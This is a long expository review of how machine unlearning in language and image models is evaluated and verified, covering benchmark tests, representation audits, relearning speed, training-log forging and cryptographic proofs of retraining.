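One change to the test was to ask two TOFU questions at once. The first asked for the name of an author in the forget set, born in Astana, and the second for the name of an author outside it, born in Accra. A retrained model made up an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals refused to answer both. Liu, Wang and colleagues' system answered both correctly, including the one it was supposed to block. The refusal-trained model and Liu, Wang and colleagues' system had both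 done well when the questions were asked separately. Gradient ascent's results changed less, but the model had already lost more of its knowledge of the retained authors.

The other change affected harmless exam questions that models should still answer correctly after unlearning hazardous biology. Thaker and colleagues kept the right option in each question but replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the hazardous material. The original model generally did slightly better on the changed questions. After unlearning with RMU, the same change lowered accuracy by about 28 percentage points, to little better than guessing. An irrelevant option should not make a model that had never seen the hazardous texts fail a college biology question.

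Rewording questions can bring back answers that seemed lost. *Unlearning That Lasts* counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails all 15 paraphrases of a question, each asked both alone and after three questions about retained material. On a new set of little-known facts, this test raised unlearned models' measured accuracy on forget-set questions by as much as 29 percentage points. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, the increase was 6 to 28 points with nine paraphrases.

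Some of the increase may come from giving the model more chances to guess. The original model's score also rose, by 31 points on the little-known facts and 17 on RWKU. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of guessing an answer on each attempt would have a 26 percent chance of guessing it at least once in 15 attempts. Guesses at paraphrases of one question are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller, but measuring it requires testing a model that never saw the facts on the same paraphrases. *Unlearning That Lasts* instead treats zero correct answers as a perfect result.

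How answers are scored also matters. When *Unlearning That Lasts* replaced word overlap with another language model's judgement of whether each answer was correct, the ranking of methods on RWKU changed substantially. The judge model's scores closely matched human judgements on 400 answers, while word-overlap scores matched them poorly.

### Text related to the forget set

Someone who wants a novel's influence gone may also expect the model to know less about its plot and characters. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores on the forget set reveal what happens to that related knowledge. They fine-tuned a Llama model on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used negative preference optimization to remove one novel. A membership inference score suggested that the model had forgotten less of the fan fiction whose sentences were further from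 the novel's in the model's own representation.

This first experiment is weak evidence against the score. The fan fiction was in the training data but not in the forget set, so a model retrained without the forget set would have trained on it too. A membership inference test that still classified the fan fiction as training data would be correct. The result matters only if the goal is concept removal.

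The main experiment used new sentences, which the researchers generated separately for each model and forget set:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget set, to see which other text became more probable.
2. They generated sentences and repeatedly reworded them to move them away from the forget set in the model's representation.
3. They kept only fluent sentences whose probability had risen clearly in the first step and that were still far from the forget set.

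They then compared 100 of these sentences with forget-set sentences across three models, three forget sets, two unlearning methods and seven scores, for a total of 126 comparisons. They called a score inconsistent if its averages for the two groups differed by more than half a standard deviation, which happened in 77 comparisons (61.1 percent).

| Forget set | Inconsistent comparisons | Related sentences scored as less forgotten |
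|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 of 42 | 38 |
| Toxic comments | 17 of 42 | 15 |
| Hazardous biology | 22 of 42 | 15 |

The effect almost always appeared for the novel but was much less consistent for the other two sets. In nine comparisons, the related sentences looked more forgotten than the forget set. The overall figure also depends on the minimum distance the researchers required between the sentences and the forget set, since the differences generally grew with that distance. Without a retrained model to compare against, the experiment can't show how much of the related knowledge should have disappeared.

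Jia and colleagues designed the test to find counterexamples, and they note that a score can agree on both groups of sentences and still be unreliable. They also say that the test doesn't apply to privacy requests to remove particular records. For concept removal, they raise the more troubling possibility that every score leads to a different conclusion on some related text. In that case, no score could establish that a model has lost a whole subject.

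### Tests that disagree about the same model

Two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about a model even when they use the same questions. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a test that puts an automatically chosen text before each WMDP biology question to bring back lost knowledge. The model was right 53.9 percent of the time when they took the most probable of the letters A to D as its answer, but only 26.3 percent of the time when they checked the answers it wrote out. The first figure suggests that much of the knowledge remained, and the second that the model could make little use of it.

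The answer format can also reverse a comparison between methods. Feng and colleagues measured how often adding a short text was enough to get the right answer. When the model only had to rank the four answer letters, RMU and negative preference optimization both seemed to have removed a little knowledge. When the right letter had to be the most probable of all possible tokens, both seemed to have removed a lot. When the model had to write the answer, RMU still seemed to have removed some knowledge on the biology and computer security questions, but the model trained with negative preference optimization tended to do better than the original model.

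Tests can also supply the knowledge they are supposed to detect. Feng and colleagues found that adding a certain text raised an ordinary model's accuracy on the biology questions from 39.9 to 53.8 percent, although that model had never undergone unlearning. They chose the text with the help of a copy trained on the test's answers, so the example is artificial, but it shows that a higher score after such a test need not mean that hidden knowledge has come back. TOFU has a related weakness. A model released before TOFU existed got better at multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors after training only on questions about others, evidently because the questions share patterns that help a model guess.

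Some evaluation errors make unlearning look worse than it is, while others make it look better. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared 12 methods on WMDP and found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates their success because it ignores what the models write. Shankar and colleagues say that studies are hard to compare directly because researchers have no common standard for evaluation.

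Ataee and Triantafillou found that methods with similar forgetting scores can change a model in very different ways. Their framework, TRIAGE, measures how sensitive a model's loss is to each weight, and how much unlearning changes that sensitivity, for the hazardous text, harmless text from the same field and general text. The table gives results for three methods on an eight-billion-weight Llama model.

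| Method | Change on hazardous text | Change on related harmless text | Change on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.23% |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% |

TRIAGE sorts methods into four classes. It classes RSV as having done nothing, because every change is below 1.5 percent. It classes RMU as partly localised, because the hazardous text changed more than the related text, and Adaptive RMU as causing mainly collateral change, because the related text changed more. The fourth class is for methods that affect general text about as much as the target. The distinction between RMU and Adaptive RMU is doubtful here, since the margins of error on the related text are more than one percentage point and the ranges overlap. The difference between RSV and the other two is far too large to be due to sampling error.

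The classes describe how much a model changed and where, and Ataee and Triantafillou stress that a large change doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The same method can also fall into a different class when the model or benchmark changes. Their results support Thaker and colleagues' finding that RMU harms nearby knowledge. After RMU, the average probability the model gave each token fell about ten-thousandfold on the hazardous text and a hundredfold on the related harmless text. General text was unaffected, so a test of general ability alone would miss the damage to related knowledge.

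### When outputs are all that matters

The usual reply to these objections is that people who use a model only through a website or API have no access to its weights. If no prompt can make a clinical assistant reveal a patient's HIV treatment, users cannot learn about the treatment from it, whatever the weights contain. Thaker and colleagues accept that filters are a reasonable solution for models accessed this way and may work better than changing the weights. Some deletion laws may also require only that a company stop disclosing the information.

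Matching the outputs of a model retrained without the data is enough when the complaint is about disclosure, recitation or dangerous instructions, but not when someone objects to the use of their data in training. Two models can produce identical outputs and still differ internally. A company could in principle reproduce the retrained model's outputs while still using the original model to draft every answer.

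The filter also works only if people can't access the weights. If the company publishes them, shares them with a partner or has them stolen, whoever gets them can remove the filter. The company's own engineers also have access. If they build the next product on the same model, or use the unfiltered model to write training text for another one, the data can influence outputs that the original filter doesn't check.

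Even a closed interface can reveal more than text. Thaker and colleagues recommend stating whether users can see token probabilities, how many questions they can ask, whether repeated questions get different answers, and whether anyone still has access to an earlier version. An interface that offers fine-tuning also lets customers change the model without downloading it. A claim based on outputs therefore holds only for the interface that was tested, and the company would have to test again after adding any of these features.

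For a model that meets these conditions, the right test is whether a user can learn anything from its replies. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* describes a test in which an observer sees only the text. The tester rewrites each forget-set question, substituting the name and details of an invented author who appears nowhere in the training data. A score based on signs of abnormality, such as very short replies, then measures whether the answers about the forgotten authors stand out from those about the invented ones. The paper assumes, without measuring it, that a retrained model would score exactly at chance. That is plausible if the invented authors closely resemble the forgotten ones.

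But the reply concerns everything the model might output, and a test covers only a sample. The operator of a closed service can at least draw that sample at random from the prompts people actually enter, which an outside tester cannot do. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts about the removed subject produce no leaks, the limit of about 0.1 percent applies to real use during the period sampled. It would no longer apply if users began asking in a new language or for a new purpose, so the operator would have to keep sampling for as long as the service ran.

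## Testing internal representations and relearning speed

Someone with access to a model's weights can look for traces of the removed data that never appear in its replies. They can compare how the unlearned and retrained models represent the same input. They can also train the unlearned model a little further and measure how quickly the removed content returns.

### Identical outputs from different representations

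In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan prove that a model can match a retrained model's outputs on all the training data and still represent the forget set differently. The proof concerns a classifier whose last step multiplies the representation h by a matrix W. If the representation has more numbers than there are classes, some nonzero vector z satisfies Wz = 0, so W(h + z) = Wh. Adding z to the representation of every forget-set example therefore leaves all the outputs unchanged. For example, if the output is the sum of two numbers, the representations (2, 3) and (7, −2) both give 5, and z is (5, −5).

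This z is the same for every forget-set example, so it marks which examples belong to the set but contains none of their content. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' construction does preserve content, because it keeps the original model's features but gives them weights of zero. Neither proof shows that ordinary unlearning methods produce such models.

The last step of a language model may have no direction that is completely invisible in the output. Llama-2 7B, for instance, calculates scores for 32,000 tokens from only 4,096 numbers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* proves a version of the result that needs only a nearly invisible direction. Let ε be the most that moving the representation one unit in that direction changes any token's score, ignoring changes that shift all the scores equally. Under assumptions that include normally distributed noise with variance τ²,

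information about the fact in the representation ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

information about the fact in the next token ≤ ε² · V

V is the variance of the fact's effect along the direction, and N is a related measure that equals V if the effect is normally distributed. With N = V = 3, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the representation contains at least one bit of information about the fact, while the next token reveals at most about 0.0004 bits. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the first line includes information that came from the prompt, while the second counts only what the token adds to it.

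### Ten retrained models as a measure of normal variation

Yong and colleagues then measured how far real unlearned models are from retrained ones. All their experiments used image classifiers, not language models. In the main experiment, they trained a classifier to sort 50,000 small photographs into ten classes and then tried to make it forget one class. They also trained ten models without that class, each with a different random seed, which took less than an hour on one specialised processor.

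They compared representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, the tester makes a table of how similarly the model represents every pair of images, then compares the two tables:

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

X and Y are the two models' representations of the same images, XXᵀ and YYᵀ are the tables of relations between those images, and ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The score ranges from 0 to 1. It compares relations between images instead of individual numbers because two training runs may store the same feature in different places.

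| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | CKA with retrained models, forgotten class | Accuracy of a new classifier on the representations | Passes needed to relearn from five images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.58 | 98% | – |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.80 | 45% | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 46% | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | 75% | Never (0 of 3 runs) |
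| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 70% | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.63 | 70% | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |

The normal range between retrained models was 0.78 to 0.84. Another retrained model, kept out of the ten, scored 0.80. SCRUB scored 0.52 and Amnesiac scored 0.09, although neither recognised any image of the forgotten class and both still classified about 98 or 99 percent of the other images correctly. Both scores are below the original model's 0.58, so these methods moved the representations further from those of the retrained models than they were before unlearning.

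A low score shows that a model differs from retrained ones, but the difference may be damage rather than traces of the removed content. For example, a model treated with another method, UNSIR, scored only 0.02, but its accuracy on the classes it should have kept had fallen to 28 percent. Yong and colleagues treat a score outside their range as evidence of a mismatch, but they don't treat a score inside it as proof that the data is gone.

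The fourth column comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's frozen representations. Even with the retrained model, the probe recognised the forgotten class 45 percent of the time, because features learned from other photographs also help to identify it. SCRUB scored almost the same as retraining on this test. POUR-P, a variant of POUR-D, had a higher CKA than SCRUB, at 0.63, but its probe was right 83 percent of the time, so a model can pass one internal test and fail another.

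CKA did not predict relearning either. Amnesiac had by far the lowest CKA score of the methods in the table, yet it never regained 90 percent accuracy on the forgotten class. SCRUB regained it almost immediately, but by then it misclassified every image from the other classes. SSD and POUR-D are clearer evidence of leftover knowledge, because they relearned faster than the retrained models and kept more of their other abilities.

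### Audits of language models

CKA is much less informative for language models. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compared 20 scores using Dorna and colleagues' test of how well a score separates models that trained on TOFU's forget-set facts from models that did not. A score built on CKA reached only 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, far below the truth ratio's 0.95. The researchers' own Unlearning Depth Score reached 0.97. It uses activation patching, which copies a representation from one model into another partway through a calculation:

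1. The original model reads a forget-set question with its answer, and the tester records the log probability of the key words in the answer.
2. At one layer, the tester replaces the original model's representation with the retrained model's and records how far the log probability falls. A large fall means that the original model has information at that layer which the retrained model lacks.
3. The tester does the same with the unlearned model's representation, divides this fall by the one in step 2, and limits the result to between 0 and 1.
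4. The tester averages the results over the layers, giving more weight to those with a larger fall in step 2.

Suppose the retrained model's representations lower the answer's log probability by 2 and 3 at two layers, and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.5 and 2.4. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.8, and the score is (0.5 + 2.4)/5 = 0.58. A score of 1 means that the answer is as hard to recover as from the retrained model. A model that had never seen half of the forget set scored about 0.5, as it should. But the score is capped at 1, so it can't be used to detect over-forgetting, since a scrambled representation would also lower the log probability.

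*TULIP* (2026) raises a more general objection to activation patching. If the model that receives the representation already knows the fact, its later layers may supply the answer. In Lee, Kim and Jo's test, the receiver is the original model, so a representation that only identified Evelyn Desmet might be enough for it to add "Brussels". Comparing the result with the retrained model's reduces this problem but may not remove it. *TULIP* instead copies representations into a model that never learned the fact, so apart from lucky guesses, the answer must come from the copied representation. It finds that beyond a certain layer, such a model can turn the representations into the answer just as well.

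Another kind of audit trains a decoder to turn a layer's representations into text. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* trains one for each layer on 80 percent of the forget-set questions and tests it on the rest. After negative preference optimization, a Llama model gave 2004 as the year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, but a decoder attached three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. For nearly all the methods tested on TOFU, decoders recovered more from the hidden layers than appeared in the model's replies. However, a decoder trained on most of the forget set would probably recover some answers from a retrained model too, so the audit should measure how much more it recovers from the unlearned one.

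The same problem affects the measure proposed by Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. They found that a simple classifier could still identify forget-set texts from an unlearned model's representations. They define "residual knowledge" as the information about whether a text is in the forget set that the original and unlearned models share, and suggest that a value near zero could serve as a certificate. But a model that never saw the forget set will also represent texts about different people differently, so it could score clearly above zero despite having no residual knowledge in the ordinary sense.

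In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a retrained model with 398 publicly available models that were meant to have forgotten 20 authors from the TOFU benchmark. They asked questions that pointed to an author without giving the name, and estimated which words the middle and later layers were making more likely. They counted an author as accessible if part of the name was among the top ten words even though the model did not write it.

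On a scale where the retrained model scores 0 and the original scores 1, the median unlearned model scored 0.69. Access was higher than in the retrained model in 85 percent of the unlearned models, and significantly higher in 73 percent. The median score was 0 for models unlearned with negative preference optimization and 1 for models trained by one method to reply "I don't know". The main score measures whether a model still connects clues to an author's name, so it is weaker evidence about other facts, such as a birthplace.

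Testers can also try to recover an answer by changing the model's internal representations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, add random noise to the name in a question, measure how this changes each layer, and add the difference back while the model answers. When gradient ascent had been used to unlearn two TOFU authors, this raised word overlap with the correct answers from 0.50 to 0.59, but that test had only 16 questions. Results for other unlearning methods were mixed. In several tests on real people, the unlearned model scored higher than the original even before the intervention, so word overlap was probably too crude a measure of how much knowledge the model retained.

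### Whether edits reach the weights that hold the data

A different approach is to check which weights a method changed. This is difficult because nobody normally knows which weights store a particular fact, and using one method of locating facts to check another is circular. In LACUNA (July 2026), Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding before training which weights could store which facts. They taught OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights personal details of 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups, and text about each group could change only its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. Three of the groups supplied the forget set.

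The localisation score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget set's share shows more sign of the edit than a randomly chosen weight outside it. A method that edited weights regardless of their location would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, although its outputs suggested very good forgetting. A simple method in which the researchers specified the weights to change scored 0.915.

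They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and asked the models 200 times for each of 100 forgotten email addresses. The method given the data's location leaked the fewest addresses and SimNPO somewhat more, while two methods that try to locate the data leaked many. For phone and licence numbers, however, SimNPO was as resistant as the method given the location, so missing the right weights does not always make the data easy to recover.

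Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not store memories in such a confined way. The retraining standard also does not require localisation. A model retrained from scratch with a different seed would differ from the original in nearly every weight, so it would score close to 0.5 even though it had never seen the data.

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) put parts of the original model back into the unlearned one to see which restored the answers. According to Lee, Kim and Jo, this showed that fine-tuning had changed how strongly the last layers activated stored knowledge but had left the knowledge intact.

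### How fast the content returns

A relearning test trains the unlearned model on a small amount of text and records how soon the removed content comes back. Fast relearning does not prove that any of that content remained in the model, because related knowledge also speeds up learning. A model trained on text about other Belgian novelists may learn Desmet's details quickly even if her name never appeared in its training data.

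The tester therefore needs to give a retrained model the same training as the unlearned one. Suppose the unlearned model answers half the questions about Desmet after 40 steps. If the retrained model needs 50 steps, most of the improvement is new learning. If it needs 400, the unlearned model had a large head start. *Lost but not erased* (2026) calls such a head start "savings" and uses it to look for traces of a lost first language in speech models. It also swaps layers between models to find which layers give the advantage.

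Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a language model can relearn data faster than a model that never saw it, even when the two models' outputs nearly match. They trained one model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two models' predictions were almost the same. When they next trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster.

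The researchers also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the same predictions. It learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model, so the imitator's advantage came from its old weights, not the imitation. They found the same pattern when removing multiplication and division. These were small models losing whole skills, and half the bilingual model's training text was Korean, so the advantage from a single document could be far smaller.

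Song and colleagues tested the recovery of individual facts by fine-tuning unlearned models on some of the forgotten TOFU authors and asking about the others. They then subtracted the share of answers that a retrained model also gave after the same training. Models in which the authors' names were more accessible internally before relearning tended to recover in fewer steps, with a correlation of −0.70. Internal access was more weakly correlated with the share of facts recovered, at 0.35, and only 0.18 among models that had done well on an output test. The audit's accuracy at predicting which facts would return was close to chance. The audit can help a developer choose between two models, but it is little use for telling one person whether their own record might come back.

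The audit also became misleading when the researchers used it as a training target. Penalising internal access lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after relearning rose from 28 to 39 percent. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* had more success with a method that trains the model against decoders and keeps improving the decoders as the model changes. After that model relearned part of the forget set of news articles, its recitation score was 27, compared with 42 for a model that had undergone negative preference optimization. A retrained model would score about 21 without any relearning, but a fair comparison needs its score after the same additional training. With either method, a tester should use an audit that the developer did not train against.

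The result also depends on the training text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that training on text with sentence structure similar to the forgotten data restores more of the forgotten content than training on text about the same topic. A model might therefore pass a test that uses articles about Belgian novelists, but recover Desmet's birthplace after training on unrelated questions worded like those in TOFU.

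If a model recovers removed facts after training on text that does not contain them, it is less likely to have learned them anew. *Unlearning That Lasts* removed little-known historical facts from a Llama model by combining gradient ascent with training on retained data, then fine-tuned the model on unrelated material. Its accuracy on the removed facts rose from 2 to 51 percent. With five times as many unlearning steps, accuracy rose only from 0 to 1 percent, but the extra steps had badly damaged the model. Its replies scored 0.03 in comparisons with the original model's, where 0.5 would mean equal quality. Slow relearning can therefore be a sign of damage.

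Even with a retrained control, results from one dataset may not apply to another. In *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, every unlearned model recovered less of the forgotten class than the control did on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces.

For facts from pretraining, a tester rarely has a retrained model to use as a control. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* could serve as controls for hazardous biology. For a real novelist, a tester could teach the unlearned model facts about the novelist and equally obscure facts about an invented writer, in the same wording, and compare how fast it learns each set. If it learned the novelist's facts much faster, that would be good evidence of leftover traces, as long as the retain set did not already contain those facts. Equal speeds would be harder to interpret, because over-forgetting can make the true answers initially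 less likely than the invented ones, which can hide a speedup from leftover traces.

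## Proving the removal to someone outside the company

Suppose a novelist asks a company to remove her books from its language model, and the company says it has. She can check this only through the model's replies, because she cannot see the weights, the training data or the original model. Most of the tests described so far need things that only the company has, such as access to the model's internal representations or enough computing power to retrain the model.

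In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) survey ways to verify unlearning. They distinguish behavioural evidence, which comes from a model's responses, from parametric evidence, which comes from its weights or the record of how those weights changed. A model can pass one check and fail another, so they warn that a company could publish only the results that make it look compliant.

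### What the person asking can check

The novelist can question the model about her plots, but correct answers may come from reviews in the retain set, and refusals may come from a filter. Membership inference scores don't help much either, because she would need to know how her text would score on a model that had never trained on it. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) point out in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* that even retraining from scratch cannot demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer, so a company that has fully retrained its model has as much difficulty convincing her as one that has done nothing.

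A novelist who plans ahead can do a little better. Before publishing a book, she could plant a distinctive pattern in it, such as an invented word that always follows a certain phrase, and later check whether the model completes the phrase. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a line of research in which people plant such markers and compare a model's predictions before and after removal. If the model still completes the phrase, the company has probably left some copy of the text in the training data. If it no longer does, that is weaker evidence of removal, because the company may have suppressed only the marker. Markers also don't help with books that the model has already trained on.

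### Why the weights do not identify the data

Even access to the weights would not let an outsider confirm the removal. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, consider a company that claims to have removed an example but has not changed its model. Each training step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and uses the result to update the weights, so two different batches with the same average gradient produce exactly the same step.

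Different training data can produce the same weights. For example, take a model with a single weight, θ, that predicts θ for every number in its training data. Its loss on a number x is (θ − x)², so the average gradient for a batch is 2(θ − m), where m is the batch's mean. The batches (1, 3) and (2, 2) both have a mean of 2, so they give the same gradient whatever θ is. If θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step on either batch moves it to 0.4. Someone who sees only the 0.4 cannot tell whether the data included a 3.

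Suppose the full training data is 1, 2, 2 and 3, and someone asks the company to remove the 3. Training on all four numbers gives a model near their mean, 2. Retraining on the other three with random batches would usually give a model near 1.67, but a run whose batches happened to contain only the 2s would end at 2, like the original model. The original model could therefore have come from training on the retain set alone, although ordinary retraining would be very unlikely to produce it.

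Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning should not be defined as reaching weights that training without the data could have produced, because a company might meet that definition by doing nothing. The (ε, δ) definition avoids this problem, but no one can confirm from one set of weights that a method meets it. They therefore argue that even a method with a proven guarantee needs a separate check that the company used it.

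A training log contains much more information than the finished weights. One type of log, called a proof of learning, includes saved copies of the model, the batch used at each step and the training settings. A verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the next step and checks that the result is close enough to the next saved copy. Some tolerance is usually necessary because processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

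Researchers designed these logs to expose people who steal a finished model. A thief would have to invent an entire plausible log, but a company that falsely claims to have removed data already has a genuine one, in which only the steps that used the data contradict its claim. Thudi and colleagues show that other data can sometimes also account for those steps.

The proof relies on the fact that batch averages vary less as batches grow. If gradients have a total variance of σ², the chance that a batch's average is more than ε from its expected value is at most σ²/(bε²), where b is the batch size. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10 percent for batches of 1,000 and 0.1 percent for batches of 100,000. Two large batches from the same source will therefore usually produce almost the same step, even if they share no examples. The strongest version of the theorem assumes that the company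 can choose any batch size and collect unlimited new data.

They also tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, they found substitutes that reproduced a training step to within about 0.000001, measured as the distance between the two sets of weights. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced a model, and that a company can prove it only by letting someone else audit that procedure.

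### How hard substitution is in practice

Substitution is harder for the digit-recognition network than in the one-weight example, where a batch has to match only one number. The network has 61,706 weights, and a perfect substitute would have to match the gradient for all of them at once.

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) presents the first proof that such substitution can be impossible. If a saved copy of a model meets certain conditions, which a verifier can check, no other batch from the data under consideration could have produced exactly the same next step. The results appear in Baluta's doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023). All 55 saved copies tested, from three small image networks, met the conditions when the calculations used 26-bit fixed-precision numbers. In a summary of a talk on these results, Baluta suggests that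 courts could use such a check when artists accuse a company of training on their work.

These results require the verifier to reproduce each step with no error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider this unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable. They measured how much the results of a training step vary when someone repeats it honestly. The table gives the largest differences for the digit-recognition network with batches of 100.

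| How the verifier repeats the step | Largest difference in the weights |
|---|---|
| Same type of processor, usual settings | about 0.00000001 |
| Different type of processor, usual settings | about 0.0000001 |
| Same type of processor, fixed order of operations | 0 |
| Different type of processor, fixed order of operations | about 0.000001 |

Suliman and colleagues then compared this normal variation with the errors left by published substitution methods. When a method had to replace a whole batch, its error was at least 10,000 times the largest normal variation at two common levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times at a third, called bfloat16. A verifier who has measured the normal variation would notice errors this large. Replacing one example in a large batch left a much smaller error, because the other examples dominated the average. In bfloat16, replacing one example in 100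 sometimes left an error no larger than normal variation. But the results varied from step to step, and a company would have to account for every step that used the example.

A tolerance that is too strict can also make an honest company fail the check. Suppose a verifier measures a variation of 0.00000001 on one type of processor and uses that as the limit. An honest log from another type could differ by 0.000001 and fail. If the verifier raises the limit enough to pass that log, it will be about as large as the smallest substitution errors that Thudi and colleagues reported. Verifiers therefore need to know what hardware the company used and, ideally, have access to it.

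Better methods might find substitutes with no error. Suliman and colleagues show that for simple networks, finding them amounts to solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. But most solutions are not valid data, for example because they contain impossible pixel values. Suliman and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that finding a valid one may be computationally infeasible even for very simple models.

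### How rare suitable substitutes are

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, estimate how much of the space of possible inputs could serve as a substitute. They consider all the inputs whose gradient is within ε of the original example's gradient. Leaving out constants, they prove that the volume of this set is at most

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of values that describe an input, and r is roughly the number of directions in which an input can change without much effect on the gradient. With d = 10, r = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. With r = 8, the bound rises to 0.01, so the result is much weaker for a model that ignores most differences between inputs.

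The proof assumes that the loss changes smoothly almost everywhere and that ε is small. To infer a small probability from a small volume, Dixit and colleagues also assume that the data isn't concentrated on a few points. Under these assumptions, an input drawn at random would almost never be a suitable substitute.

A company looking for a substitute would not draw inputs at random, though. Dixit and colleagues allow it to choose data from anywhere, including outside the original dataset, and give an example of two very different inputs with almost identical gradients. They reply that deliberately constructed data would look unusual, so an auditor could detect it by comparing the claimed batches with ordinary data. This is reasonable, but a theorem about volume does not show how well such a test would work.

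The assumptions also fit text poorly. Text is made of separate tokens, so a volume in a continuous space does not translate directly into a share of possible passages. Web text contains many exact copies, and a copy has the same gradient as the original. If a copy of the removed passage remains in the retain set, a log can list that copy instead, and a verifier will find no numerical error.

### What the replies leave standing

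These replies make a false training log much harder to produce than Thudi and colleagues' first experiments suggested. But they do not help someone who has only the weights, because every check requires the saved copies of the model and the batches used between them. The novelist has neither, and a company would be reluctant to give her a record of its entire training data.

The experiments also used small models. The largest model Suliman and colleagues tested had 5.7 million weights, and their only language model had about 660,000. Developers commonly train large language models in bfloat16 with very large batches, the conditions in which a single substituted example is hardest to detect. So the evidence that verifiers can reliably detect substitution is weakest for the models that most removal requests now concern.

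A simpler way for an auditor to catch a company that did nothing is to keep a fingerprint of the original weights, which is a short code calculated from them. If the current weights had the same fingerprint, that would show they had not changed, and ordinary retraining would almost never reproduce them exactly. This check doesn't help if the company denies ever having used the data, because nobody would have had a reason to fingerprint an earlier model.

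### Auditing the procedure

Thudi and colleagues argue that a claim of unlearning requires a procedure that can remove the data's influence and evidence that the company carried it out correctly. Even if an auditor confirms that a company ran gradient ascent for exactly 60 steps, the data's influence could still be in the model. Retraining meets the first requirement because it never uses the forget set, so only the second needs to be checked.

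Suppose a training run has a million steps and the novelist's text appeared in one of them. An auditor who repeats 1,000 randomly chosen steps has only a 0.1 percent chance of including that one. If the company had deposited a fingerprint of its log with a third party before the request arrived, the auditor could detect any later change to the log. The auditor could then look up where the text appeared and concentrate on that part of the run.

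Thudi and colleagues expect that verifying a whole training run would cost too much for ordinary users, and suggest that a regulator could do it for them. The novelist would then have to trust the regulator instead of the company. The regulator would also need to confirm that the public uses the model it audited, because a training log is evidence only about the model it records.

### Cryptographic proofs of retraining

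Cryptography can replace some of this trust. A commitment is a short code that binds a company to the exact contents of a file without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Together they let a company prove that a particular model came from a particular training procedure and dataset, without revealing the model or the data.

In Wang and colleagues' framework, the process has four steps:

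1. The company trains a model on data from several owners, with commitments to the data and the model.
2. An owner privately tells the company which of her items to remove.
3. The company retrains from scratch without those items and publishes a commitment to the new model.
4. It publishes a proof that the new model came from the committed data with those items left out.

The framework leaves items out by adding a hidden table of ones and zeros that switches pieces of data on or off in every calculation. The table can switch off a whole example, a label, or part of an example, such as the pixels that show someone's face. The dataset stays the same, so the company can reuse much of the proof machinery. The table also hides which items people have removed and how many.

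A company could prove that every calculation was correct and still have chosen its batches unfairly. Wang and colleagues therefore require the company to choose them with a verifiable random function, which produces random-looking numbers along with a proof that nobody tampered with them. In the one-weight example, a long training run would then be very unlikely to use only the two 2s.

Random selection does not solve the problem of copies, because a batch with a copy of the removed text affects the model in the same way as a batch with the original. Wang and colleagues add a proof that compares the removed item's effect on the model with that of each item in a batch, and flags any item whose effect is too similar. Two people may have supplied the same text independently, so a flag is not evidence of cheating. No proof can settle whether the removal request also covers the other person's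 copy, so someone must decide.

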